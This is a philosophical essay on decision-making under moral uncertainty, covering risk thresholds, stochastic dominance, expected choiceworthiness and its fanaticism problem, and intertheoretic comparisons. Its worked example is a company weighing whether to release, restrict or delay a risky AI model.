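Lee-Stronach's version compares a possibility with its most likely alternative instead of using a fixed cut-off. Barrington replies that the problem remains in another form. If the safe outcome is split into two equally likely versions, the disaster becomes twice as probable relative to its most likely alternative, and an act that was permissible becomes forbidden.

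People who ignore a risk also ignore how large it is. Barrington imagines a clinician who may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary vaccine dose has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing the patient, and a dose that the clinician has dyed pink for fun has a 1-in-a-million chance. Under this rule both risks count as zero, so the clinician has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose. The rule also ignores how severe the harm would be. A negligible chance of a car hitting a pedestrian counts as no worse if the collision would also launch the world's nuclear weapons. And someone who treats a 1-in-365 chance as zero will refuse to bet a penny on it for a prize of a billion dollars. A company that ignored its 0.5% risk would see no point in even the cheapest emergency plan.

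Barrington's alternative rules out acts that are too risky, then weighs everything about the remaining acts, including their risk. With a limit of 0.2% and the balancing theory's weights, this removes Release and favours Restrict, which scores 6.5 points to Delay's −0.05. The company would still pay for an emergency plan and prefer the safer of two otherwise equal models. But someone must choose the limit, and a 1% limit applied to each act separately would allow all three of the earlier releases.

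### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney tries to derive a limit from a principle that hardly anyone would reject. Suppose you can choose one of two free tickets for a fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails, and a losing ticket pays nothing. Although Heads will turn out better if the coin lands heads, both tickets have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, and only Tails can pay $2. Tails *stochastically dominates* Heads, which means that it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Choosing Heads would be hard to defend, because anything good about it is at least as likely with Tails.

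Tarsney then supposes that you have tickets to a game this afternoon, but may have promised your friend Petunia that you would help paint her house. You can't remember whether you did, and you can't reach her. You believe in an absolute duty to keep promises, so keeping one is better than any merely enjoyable afternoon, and breaking one is worse than any dull afternoon. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Let *p* be the probability that you promised.

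| Result at least as good as | Chance if you paint | Chance if you go to the game |
|---|---|---|
| breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |
| painting without having promised (5) | 1 | 1 − *p* |
| seeing the game without having promised (20) | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| keeping a promise | *p* | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level, except perhaps that of seeing the game with a clear conscience. For that level, *p* must be at least 1 − *p*, so painting dominates when *p* is 0.5 or more. Below 0.5, dominance doesn't determine which option to choose. The threshold depends on how the results are ranked, so it would be the same whether the value of keeping a promise were infinite or merely very large.

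The limit changes if other things are uncertain. Suppose your team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and a loss would make the game worse than painting. The chance that the game gives a result worth at least 20 then falls to two-thirds of 1 − *p*, and painting dominates once *p* reaches 0.4.

A risk limit of 0.5 is extremely lax. Tarsney concedes that a judge shouldn't feel free to punish someone with a 49% chance of being innocent, and that dominance in these simple cases treats killing and white lies alike. Tarsney replies that dominance sets a minimum, to which a theory can add stricter rules. Tarsney also reports that if the agent is very unsure about the background value of every option, the limit can fall arbitrarily close to zero and starts to depend on how serious the breach is. Tarsney leaves open whether that kind of background uncertainty belongs in a theory of absolute duties.

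### Dominance when the doubt is about morality

The same reasoning works if you know what you said to Petunia but had said it under strong painkillers, and doubt whether such a promise binds. That is moral uncertainty, so we can apply the method to a company unsure whether the lexical theory is true. It needs a single ranking that covers both theories. Following Tarsney's pattern, from best to worst:

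1. Delay, if the lexical theory is true
2. Release, if the balancing theory is true
3. Delay, if the balancing theory is true
4. Release, if the lexical theory is true

On this reading, taking the safest available option fulfills the duty, even though Delay now carries a small risk. If credence in the lexical theory is *c*, Delay has probability *c* of reaching at least the second level and Release has probability 1 − *c*, so Delay dominates Release only if *c* is at least 0.5.

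In the example, *c* is 10%. Release has a 90% chance of reaching the second level or better, compared with 10% for Delay, but it also has a 10% chance of being the worst item on the list, which Delay never is, so neither dominates the other. Restrict isn't dominated either, because it beats Delay if the balancing theory is true and beats Release if the lexical theory is true. Dominance therefore rules out none of the three options, however large the lexical theory makes the stakes.

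The ranking is open to challenge because putting Delay at the top assumes that not endangering people is supremely good if the lexical theory is true. Many people would call it merely the absence of a serious wrong. If Delay belongs on the third level whichever theory is true, Release always has some chance of doing better, so Delay doesn't dominate it at any credence short of certainty. The 0.5 therefore depends on comparing results across theories, even though the method doesn't require measuring *how much* better one result is than another.

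### Tarsney's answer to repeated risks

A limit derived from dominance faces the addition problem, as other limits do. Tarsney responds with a principle called Minimalism, which holds that only the risks of single choices matter morally. Under this principle, a series of choices is permissible if each choice in it is. Tarsney argues that because absolute duties never allow trade-offs between occasions, there is no reason to add up breaches over time. For example, you may not tell a lie now to avoid telling five later.

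Tarsney counts choices by how many things you can control independently, regardless of how many physical movements you make. Shooting two skiers with one bullet is two choices if you could have shot either alone. Launching three models on one morning is three choices if the company could have held any of them back. But if a customer will take only all three models or none, the company has one choice, with a risk of 1.49%, and a 1% limit forbids the sale. The company may therefore sell the models separately but not as a package, even though the same customer would receive the same models at the same risk. Tarsney admits that results like this are very counterintuitive, but argues that absolutists who permit any risk at all must accept something at least as odd.

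Minimalism also puts no limit on the total risk. With a 1% limit on each choice, a company could release 139 models at 0.5% each, and a disaster would then be more likely than not. After 1,000 releases, its probability would be about 99.3%. This might be tolerable for a duty to avoid personal wrongdoing, but it is a poor fit for a duty owed to the public, who bear the total risk.

Doubt about the lexical theory does not add up across releases like this. If the theory is true of the first release, it is true of the third, so the chance that it forbids at least one of them is still 10%. The company needs to solve the addition problem for the dangers of its models, but not for its uncertainty between the two theories.

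## Maximising expected choiceworthiness, and how a small credence can take over

Stochastic dominance left the company free to choose any of its three options, because the method takes no account of how much better one option is than another. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) does. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls it the most prominent theory of how to act under moral uncertainty. The agent multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each moral theory by their credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. For an option A and theories numbered 1 to *n*, with credences *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the total is:

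EC(A) = *c*₁ × CW₁(A) + *c*₂ × CW₂(A) + … + *c*ₙ × CWₙ(A)

In Baker's example, someone can avoid trivial social awkwardness by lying. They have a credence of one third in Kantian ethics, which forbids the lie, and two thirds in utilitarianism, which slightly favours it.

| Option | Kantian ethics (1/3) | Utilitarianism (2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
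| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

They should tell the truth, even though they think lying is twice as likely to be right as wrong, because lying might be a serious wrong, while telling the truth would be a minor one at worst. This calculation assumes that a point means the same thing on both theories. The next section is about whether such a common scale exists.

### The case for averaging

Part of the argument for MEC is that the stakes should matter. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) describes someone who can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. This person has a 51% credence that causing harm is no worse than allowing it, in which case intervening is slightly better. Intervening still seems reckless, because it is a grave wrong if the other view is true.

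Their other example resembles Jill's choice between three drugs, except that the doubt is moral. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of medicine and two dying patients: Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all. Adding up the welfare that counts on each view gives these totals:

| Option | Chimpanzees don't count (50%) | Chimpanzees count fully (50%) | Average |
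|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is wrong by a small margin on both views, but it is clearly what Susan should do. MEC can therefore favour an option like Restrict, which neither of the company's theories ranks first.

The rest of the argument is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. People weigh risks the same way whether their doubts concern biology or history, so it would be odd if moral doubts alone needed a different method. It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if they are necessarily true or false, because we can do the same for claims about the digits of π, which are also necessary. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit should pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if that digit is a 7.

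MacAskill and Ord add the case of Sophie, who is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person. If factual and moral doubts called for different methods, it could be worth her spending a great deal to find out which kind she has, which seems bizarre.

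This is a good argument for treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, but a weaker one for averaging in particular, since people disagree about how to handle factual risk. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and would adopt a risk-averse theory for moral uncertainty if it turned out to be correct for factual uncertainty.

### When a minority theory wins

A theory with a low credence doesn't automatically decide what to do under MEC. Peter Singer has argued that failing to give much of one's income to the global poor is as bad as walking past a drowning child. Critics object that under MEC, even people who doubt Singer's argument would have to give the money away. MacAskill and colleagues reply by estimating the stakes. Saving a child's life through charity costs about $3,200. It would be wrong to refuse to spend that much to save a drowning child, and probably wrong even if the money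 had only a one-in-ten chance of saving the child. At one in a hundred, this is less clear. By this rough estimate, someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's view should give, and someone with less than 1% may keep the money.

The release example works the same way if a large finite weight stands in for the lexical theory. Both theories then score investor commitments identically and differ only in the points they subtract for each 1-in-1,000 of risk. The balancing theory subtracts 0.5, and the stand-in subtracts some larger number *W*. Averaging the theories is the same as averaging these weights, so with 10% credence in the stand-in, the company should act on a weight of (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × *W*). Delay is best at any weight above 7, and the averaged weight is above 7 only when *W* is above 65.5. When *W* is between 7 and 65.5, the stand-in ranks Delay first but MEC favours Restrict.

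If the credence falls to 1%, *W* must exceed about 650 before Delay wins. At one in a million, it must exceed about 6.5 million. For any credence above zero, a large enough *W* makes Delay win. Baker calls this *finite fanaticism*. In the best-known case, Pascal's Mugging, the uncertainty is about facts. A mugger without a weapon promises to produce an astronomical amount of good in return for your wallet. You don't believe it, but your credence isn't quite zero, so the mugger can always promise enough good to give handing over the wallet the higher expected value.

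### Doug's Lie

If a theory assigns infinite stakes, it can take over however small the credence in it, as long as that credence isn't zero. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms somebody. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. Under utilitarianism, saving the lives is worth 10 points and the lie subtracts 0.01. The most natural way to represent the absolutist theory numerically is to make lying infinitely bad.

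| Option | Utilitarianism (99%) | Absolutism (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 9.99 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Don't lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Doug maximises expected choiceworthiness, he must let ten people die because of absolutism, a theory he thinks is almost certainly false. This is called swamping, and lowering his credence in absolutism to one in a billion would not change the result.

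Now take the company, with Delay's risk back at zero. Surreal numbers are the kindest representation here, because they keep Restrict ahead of Release on the lexical theory. If a mass-casualty event costs ω points, the averages are:

| Option | Balancing (90%) | Lexical (10%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 7.5 | 10 − 0.005ω | 7.75 − 0.0005ω |
| Restrict | 6.5 | 7 − 0.001ω | 6.55 − 0.0001ω |
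| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delay wins because the other two options have infinitely negative totals. Pairs of numbers would give the same result if we put the balancing theory's points in the investor entry. Baker points out that, in general, surreal numbers and pairs make arithmetic with infinities more orderly but don't prevent swamping.

Delay is a defensible choice for this company, because a one-in-ten chance that selling the model is a grave wrong is a serious reason to hold it back. But MEC would recommend Delay just as firmly at a credence of one in a billion, or if Release scored a trillion points on the balancing theory. Once the lexical theory has any ordinary positive credence, further evidence and argument about which theory is true can't change the recommendation unless they reduce that credence to zero.

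### Paralysis

The lexical theory is not the only one that can have infinite stakes. Suppose the company moves 0.1% of its credence to a theory that absolutely forbids breaking promises to investors. Release keeps all of the promises, Restrict breaks some and Delay breaks all of them. With plain infinities, the table becomes:

| Option | Balancing (89.9%) | Lexical (10%) | Absolute promise-keeping (0.1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
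|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 7.5 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |
| Restrict | 6.5 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

The three options tie, so MEC gives no reason to choose one over another. The problem gets worse if each absolute theory also treats obedience as infinitely good. Delay then scores +∞ on the lexical theory and −∞ on the promise-keeping theory, and Release scores the reverse, so both averages contain ∞ − ∞ and are undefined. Baker calls this *infinitarian paralysis*, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

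MacAskill and colleagues think that in every real decision, a reasonable person has some credence that each option is infinitely wrong and some that it is infinitely right. They concede that this problem "simply breaks MEC" if nothing is done about it.

One fix is to subtract the probability of an infinitely bad result from the probability of an infinitely good one, and choose the option with the highest score. Delay gets 10% − 0.1% = 9.9%, Release gets −9.9%, and Restrict, which is wrong under both absolute theories, gets −10.1%, so the company delays. Baker objects that this rule gives no weight to anything finite. It would rank a near-certainty of enormous suffering above a guaranteed astronomical good if the suffering came with a tiny chance of something infinitely good and an even tinier chance of something infinitely bad.

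Surreal numbers also end the paralysis, but the result is strange. Suppose absolute promise-keeping gives breaking promises to investors a value of −ω, the same value the lexical theory gives a mass-casualty event. The infinite part of Release's total is −0.0005ω, from a 10% credence in the lexical theory and a 0.5% risk of such an event. For Delay it is −0.001ω, because the credence in absolute promise-keeping is only 0.1% but the promises are certain to be broken. Release therefore ranks higher because of a theory that the company thinks is a hundred times less likely than the lexical theory. If the credence in absolute promise-keeping were below 0.05%, the company should delay. The balancing theory, with nearly 90% of the credence, doesn't affect the choice in either case.

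### Accepting the result, or denying the credence

Jacob Ross (not the W. D. Ross who defended balancing) raised the problem of swamping in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006) and offered two responses to it. One is to accept the result, even if it is counterintuitive. Ross called the conclusion "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to bet on God at almost any odds.

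The case for acceptance is stronger than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument for it that can be illustrated with a million people. You can either give a benefit to one of them, picked at random, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving them all a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way, and the gamble would give them more, so it looks better for everybody. Yet choosing it means giving up a certain good for a one-in-a-million chance of a bigger one. However, the same entry also reports that fanatical agents will sometimes make a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another available series, and will sometimes pay to avoid learning something.

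Acceptance would also have odd practical effects. Baker points out that research into high-stakes moral theories would become a top priority, and that researchers looking for ever larger infinities would soon turn from philosophy to comparative religion and mysticism. Acceptance also doesn't help with paralysis, because in that case there is no definite result to accept.

Ross also responds that we should give fanatical theories such as absolutism zero credence, or only an infinitesimal one, which would avoid the problem. MacAskill and colleagues reject this too, although they think absolutism is false. On the standard understanding, having zero credence in a theory means being certain that no evidence could ever change your mind. But if all your intellectual peers came to accept absolutism after long reflection, you should presumably reconsider. An infinitesimal credence also seems overconfident,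 given that Kant and Anscombe were absolutists, at least on some readings.

This response is even less useful to the company in the example. The company asked what to do given its own 10% confidence that public safety has lexical priority, so it can't treat that view as a far-fetched theory that somebody else proposed.

### Limiting the stakes

Another approach limits the stakes under any theory. If every score had to fall between −1,000 and 1,000, a theory with one-in-a-million credence could change an option's average score by at most 0.001 points. Many decision theorists already favour such limits for a person's own preferences, since a second billion dollars adds less to someone's life than the first.

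Moral theories often don't work that way. On total utilitarianism, every extra happy life adds as much value as the one before, without limit. Baker quotes Bradley Monton's remark that one can always consider "more sweet little orphans" who would benefit from a decision, and that the last orphan matters as much as the first. A version of utilitarianism with a ceiling on value would be a different theory, so anyone with some credence in the original would still have it, and the original would still outweigh all the others.

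No finite penalty can reproduce lexical priority at every level of risk, so a lexical theory with a limit on its stakes is a balancing theory with a high weight. The company might decide that it believed a balancing theory all along. It would then have to estimate the weight, but it would no longer have to deal with infinite stakes. It can't decide this just because the arithmetic would be easier.

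Baker considers a more indirect argument for limits. Perhaps a moral theory's scores describe the preferences a good person ought to have, and rational preferences always have limits. But it seems rational to value each additional happy day of life as much as the last. Someone even slightly unsure that rational preferences must have limits can't use that claim to dismiss every theory without limits.

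### Being cautious, or reckless, about moral risk

MEC is neutral about risk, so a 1% chance of 100 points counts as much as one point for certain. The philosopher Lara Buchak's version of expected utility theory lets an agent shrink the probabilities of better outcomes, for instance by squaring them, so that a 10% chance counts as 1%. This doesn't stop swamping, because any positive number multiplied by an infinite stake is still infinite. If the agent instead treated small probabilities as zero, they would be ignoring small risks, which leads back to the pink vaccine and the subdivided disasters of the previous section.

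A more promising idea is to keep the probabilities unchanged and compress the scores. Baker's example is the function U(*x*) = 100 × tanh(*x*/100). It hardly changes scores near zero, but it flattens out as they grow, so the result always stays between −100 and 100. This changes only how the agent responds to each theory's scores, whereas a limit on the theories would change the scores themselves.

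To test compression, Baker supposes that an agent is 99.999% confident in a moderate theory on which the first option is worth 10 points and the second 5. The agent's remaining 0.001% credence is in a fanatical theory on which the first option is worth 5 points and the second a million. MEC ranks the second option higher, by about 15 to 10. After compression, the first option ranks higher, by 9.97 to about 5.

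The function also makes the company's credence matter again. On the lexical theory, the infinitely negative scores for Release and Restrict both become −100.

| Credence in the lexical theory | Release | Restrict | Delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.3 | −4.2 | 0 | Delay |
| 5% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0 | Release |
| 1 in a million | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0 | Release |

Delay now wins only if the credence is above about 7%, a threshold that a sensible method might give. But Restrict never wins, because after compression it looks as bad as Release on the lexical theory, although it is only a fifth as dangerous.

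Baker's first objection generalises this. Suppose an agent has 49% credence in a theory on which 100,000 points are at stake, and 51% credence in a rival on which 10,000 are. The agent should surely follow the theory with ten times as much at stake, but both amounts compress to about 100, so the rival wins by 51 to 49. A different compression function would handle this case correctly but fail at some larger stakes.

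Compressing the scores also implies an attitude to risk that is uncomfortable for a safety decision. It makes the company cautious when scores are positive but risk-seeking when they are negative, because once an act is bad enough, making it a thousand times worse hardly lowers its score. To keep the duty not to endanger the public from dominating its decision, the company would have to care less and less about how badly it might breach that duty.

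Baker's second objection is that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether compressing the scores is right. Suppose they have some credence in MEC and some in compression, and try to average the two rules. When the stakes are infinite, the options differ by an infinite amount according to MEC but by only a few points according to compression. MEC therefore dominates the average, so swamping recurs when the rules themselves are averaged.

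The defender of compression could reply that nobody should average decision rules. On what Baker calls hard externalism about decision theory, people ought to follow the correct rule whether or not they know which one it is, and there is no further guidance for those who are unsure. Baker leaves this possibility open. But MEC's supporters would then have to explain why people unsure about morality deserve guidance that accounts for their doubts, when people unsure about decision theory do not.

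### Leaving out theories known to be false

Perhaps the agent can drop some theories before averaging. According to what Baker calls knowledge-first decision theory, people may disregard possibilities that they know to be false, even if their credence in them isn't quite zero. For example, you know that the mugger has no godlike powers, so you may keep your wallet.

This would rescue MEC only if people knew that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Baker doubts that anyone knows absolutism is false. No one knows that longtermism is false either, and it implies that many present choices matter enormously because they affect countless future people.

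High-stakes theories can also come from scaling up existing ones. MacAskill and colleagues believe that every moral theory has *amplifications*, which give the same rankings for the same reasons but on which everything matters *k* times as much. We usually test a moral theory by its verdicts and explanations, and an amplification shares both with the original. Even if mild amplifications are harmless, some are large enough to be fanatical, and there is no sharp point at which we could know that they become false. Baker compares this to glancing around a hall and judging that it holds at least fifty people. If it holds exactly fifty, the judgment is true but isn't knowledge, because you would have judged the same with forty-nine.

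Amplifications show that a small credence can swamp the average in favour of release, just as a small credence in lexical priority can in favour of safety. Suppose the company has 10% credence in a stand-in for the lexical theory with a weight of 1,000, which contributes −499 points to Release's average. If the company also has 0.1% credence in the balancing theory amplified a million times, on which Release scores 7.5 million, that contributes +7,500 points, and the company should put the model on sale at once.

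### Is it everybody's problem?

MacAskill and colleagues' main reply is that fanaticism isn't specific to moral uncertainty. Decisions under factual uncertainty face the same problem, because nobody should have zero credence in an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter. They expect that whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty will also solve it for moral uncertainty.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard this problem is to solve when the uncertainty is about facts. On your deathbed, you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and you accept. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the probability. After 50,000 swaps, you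 have a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** it is worth giving up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, is worth a tiny drop in its probability.
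- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

MEC is reckless if any theory in the average has unlimited stakes. Limiting or compressing the scores makes it timid, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity has problems beyond turning down some of the devil's good offers. It makes the best act here and now depend on events in remote regions of space and time that nobody can influence, because if value has a ceiling, what you should do depends on how close the world already is to it.

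They think timidity about bad outcomes is even harder to defend. Someone with that attitude would at some point be willing to make a disaster a million times larger in return for a 0.1% cut in its probability. A company that compresses its scores to stop the lexical theory from swamping the others adopts this attitude. But recklessness also has serious problems. It conflicts with plausible dominance principles, and it means preferring any chance of an infinite good, however small, to the certainty of any finite good.

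Their result helps MEC's defenders, because it shows that every way of avoiding fanaticism has serious drawbacks, even when morality isn't in doubt. But Beckstead and Thomas also argue that an agent who handles uncertainty about values with expected utility theory, and who has any credence in recklessness, must be reckless too. This supports Baker's complaint that remedies for fanaticism under factual uncertainty don't transfer to moral uncertainty. A decision theorist can adopt a timid theory of risk, but a morally uncertain agent still has to average over the reckless theories they haven't ruled out.

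*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas's paradox by defending the view that people can sometimes decline to follow decision theory without being irrational, as they did for most of history. That is reasonable advice for thought experiments about devils and muggers, but it is less useful to the company. Including the lexical theory in the calculation makes the values huge, and the company still has to decide whether to sell the model.

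MacAskill and colleagues give two further replies that are specific to morality. One is to treat absolutist theories as mere rankings and combine them by voting, so that they contribute no infinite stakes. The other is to question whether the two theories in Doug's case agree about the value of a life or about the wrongness of a lie, since the answer can reverse the result. Both replies depend on how to put different theories on one scale, as does the proposal to rescale theories so that those with equal credence have equal influence. Baker objects that such rescaling stops fanaticism only by making MEC insensitive to the stakes, when sensitivity to the stakes was a main reason for adopting MEC.

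Baker claims that fanaticism makes MEC less plausible than its rivals, not that it proves MEC false. The moral parliament and following one's favourite theory both avoid swamping because they don't average scores across theories. But they can't avoid the trilemma altogether. A company that followed the balancing theory would still have to decide how much a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous disaster should count.

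## Comparing the two theories without a common scale

The averages in the previous section depend on the assumption that a point on one theory is worth a point on the other. The scores alone cannot justify this, because they show only which options a theory ranks higher and how the gaps between them compare. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same positive number leaves the theory unchanged, so the balancing theory's 7.5, 6.5 and 0 could just as well be 750, 650 and 0.

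The choice makes no difference to someone who is certain of one theory, but it can settle everything for someone who averages two. Let a balancing weight of 1,000 stand in for the lexical theory, so that Release scores −4,990, Restrict −993 and Delay 0 on it. With 10% credence in this stand-in, the averages are:

| Balancing scores used | Release | Restrict | Delay | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
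| 7.5, 6.5, 0 | −492.25 | −93.45 | 0 | Delay |
| 750, 650, 0 | 176 | 485.7 | 0 | Restrict |
| 7,500, 6,500, 0 | 6,251 | 5,750.7 | 0 | Release |

All three rows describe the same two theories with the same credences. To choose between the rows, the company needs an intertheoretic comparison, a judgment about how much is at stake on one theory relative to another.

In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr calls this the easy problem. The hard problem arises when a theory only ranks options, so there are no gaps to compare. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is like this. On their reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two gaps is bigger.

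Carr doubts that anyone should believe a theory with so little structure. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't treat the bombing as *much* worse. Most believers in the lexical theory understand it as more than a ranking, but it still has no common scale with the balancing theory.

### The sceptics

Some philosophers think intertheoretic comparisons are impossible. James Hudson wrote in 1989 that "hedging will be quite impossible for the ethically uncertain agent", and Edward Gracely called attempts to weigh rival theories' concerns "ultimately meaningless and fruitless". According to MacAskill and colleagues, Derek Parfit described the problem as fatal to accounts of how to decide under moral uncertainty.

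The most general sceptical argument is the one in the table, that a theory's unit is arbitrary. Another is that even similar theories can be hard to compare. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. MacAskill and colleagues show that saving one life can't serve as the common unit, even though both theories imply that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years, and the prioritarian takes the square root of each person's total years of life. For a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

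Where two theories have a natural comparison, it can have absurd results. Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness is worth a unit of average happiness, an agent must support the policy unless they are more than 99.99999999% confident that only average happiness matters.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard cases show only that *some* comparisons fail, while others seem easy. For example, killing animals is a much graver wrong if they have rights like ours than if they don't. People also make sensible comparisons between moral outlooks, as when they say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous.

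The easiest comparisons are between views that differ on a single issue, because we can hold everything else fixed. The company's two theories seem to differ in this way, since they share both duties and disagree only about how the duties relate, but we can hold everything else fixed in two ways. If keeping a promise to investors matters equally on both theories, endangering the public is infinitely worse on the lexical theory, and even a small credence in that theory determines the average. If endangering the public is equally bad on both, promises to investors matter infinitely more on the balancing theory than on the lexical one. A sceptic can fairly ask what would make one of these comparisons correct rather than the other.

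### Where a common scale could come from

Tarsney proposes comparing theories through the content they share. Two theories may agree about how much pleasure contributes to an option's value even if only one also values beauty. In Carr's summary, we then scale the theories so that pleasure counts equally on both, and use that scale where they disagree. Jacob Ross made a similar proposal, using a pair of outcomes that the theories don't dispute. This approach works well when one theory simply adds something to the other. But the company's theories share two things, investor commitments and endangerment, and matching the theories on one gives a different scale from matching them on the other.

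MacAskill and colleagues defend a universal scale. In a passage Baker quotes, they say that comparisons are true because of "some independent choice-worthiness scale that is the same across different theories". An earlier version, by MacAskill alone, used an analogy with electric charge. Physicists may choose any unit of charge, but whether one object has more charge than another doesn't depend on the unit. Likewise, an act's wrongness on a given theory would be a real quantity, whatever numbers we use for it.

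A universal scale would answer the argument from arbitrary units, but the company would still have to work out where its theories fall on the scale. Such a scale would also make the amplified theories in the previous section meaningful, so the company may need to give those some credence too.

On the constructivist view that Stefan Riedener put forward in 2019, comparisons between theories are the outcome of reasonable deliberation about what to do under moral uncertainty. No facts about how theories compare hold independently of morally uncertain agents. Suppose the company concluded, on reflection, that it should be indifferent between Restrict and Delay at 10% credence in the lexical theory. If both theories count investor points equally, that judgment fixes the lexical stand-in's weight at 65.5, which the company could use in later decisions. This approach avoids any mysterious scale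 and could make the company's choices consistent with one another. It helps less with the first choice, because the company wanted the comparison in order to find out what to do.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) proposes that agents ask how much they would want each option if a given theory were true, then average the strength of those desires, weighted by their credence in each theory. This method doesn't require comparing choiceworthiness across theories. It works even with the Ten Commandments, which contain no scores or ranking, because someone can suppose that lying is forbidden and still consider how much they would then want to lie.

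Let the company's desires match the balancing scores on the supposition that the balancing theory is true, and let Delay always score 0. The outcome then depends on how strongly the company would be moved if the lexical theory were true:

| Desire for Release and Restrict if the lexical theory is true | Average for Release | Average for Restrict | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 and −1 | 6.25 | 5.75 | Release |
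| −60 and −10 | 0.75 | 4.85 | Restrict |
| −1,000 and −200 | −93.25 | −14.15 | Delay |

The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that comparing desires across different suppositions is confused, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we judge options, not part of what we judge. Makins replies that we compare beliefs this way without trouble. For example, we can ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test.

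The method avoids compulsory swamping because instrumental rationality, which concerns the best means to one's ends, doesn't require anyone to care about morality to any particular degree. That is also its weakness here, because a company that would hardly mind endangering the public, even if it knew that safety came first, is rational to choose Release. Makins accepts that such an agent may deserve moral criticism. But a conscientious company wants to know how much weight it *should* give the lexical theory, and it can't learn that from its own desires.

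### Rough comparisons

The company might be able to say roughly how the theories compare. If investor points count equally on both, it could treat every weight above 7 as an acceptable way of making the lexical theory precise, since those are the weights that put the three options in lexical order. Carr calls this imprecise choiceworthiness. There may be no single true weight for the company to be unsure about, just as Chile has no single latitude.

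One rule for such cases, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option if it has the highest average on at least one acceptable way of filling in the numbers. At 10% credence, weights up to 65.5 favour Restrict and higher ones favour Delay, so Levi's rule permits both and forbids Release. A more cautious rule picks the option whose lowest possible average is highest, which is Delay.

Levi's rule excludes Release only because of the assumption about investor points. If the lexical theory gives only a ranking, and any scores in the right order are acceptable, the gaps between scores can be as small as we like, and Levi's rule permits all three options. Carr concedes that rules of this kind are extraordinarily permissive when a theory gives only a ranking. They forbid an option only if another is at least as good on every theory and better on some.

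Carr's main difficulty arises when both theories are imprecise. Suppose the balancing weight is indeterminate between 0.5 and 5, and the lexical stand-in's weight between 20 and 64. To average them, the company must pair each way of sharpening one theory with a way of sharpening the other:

| Pairing | Average weights at 10% credence in the lexical theory | Options permitted by Levi's rule |
|---|---|---|
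| low with low, high with high | 2.45 and 10.9 | Restrict, Delay |
| low with high, high with low | 6.85 and 6.5 | Restrict |

Delay is best only when the average weight is above 7, so the pairing determines whether the company may delay. But it is hard to see what moral fact could make one pairing correct, because the theories are competitors and how we sharpen one seems to have no bearing on how we should sharpen the other.

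Allowing every pairing avoids an arbitrary choice but ignores some real connections between the theories. If two theories agree, even vaguely, about the value of self-realisation, and one of them also values happiness, then an option that produces both must rate higher on that theory than on the other, however we make the two theories precise. Some of the pairings allowed would have it rate lower.

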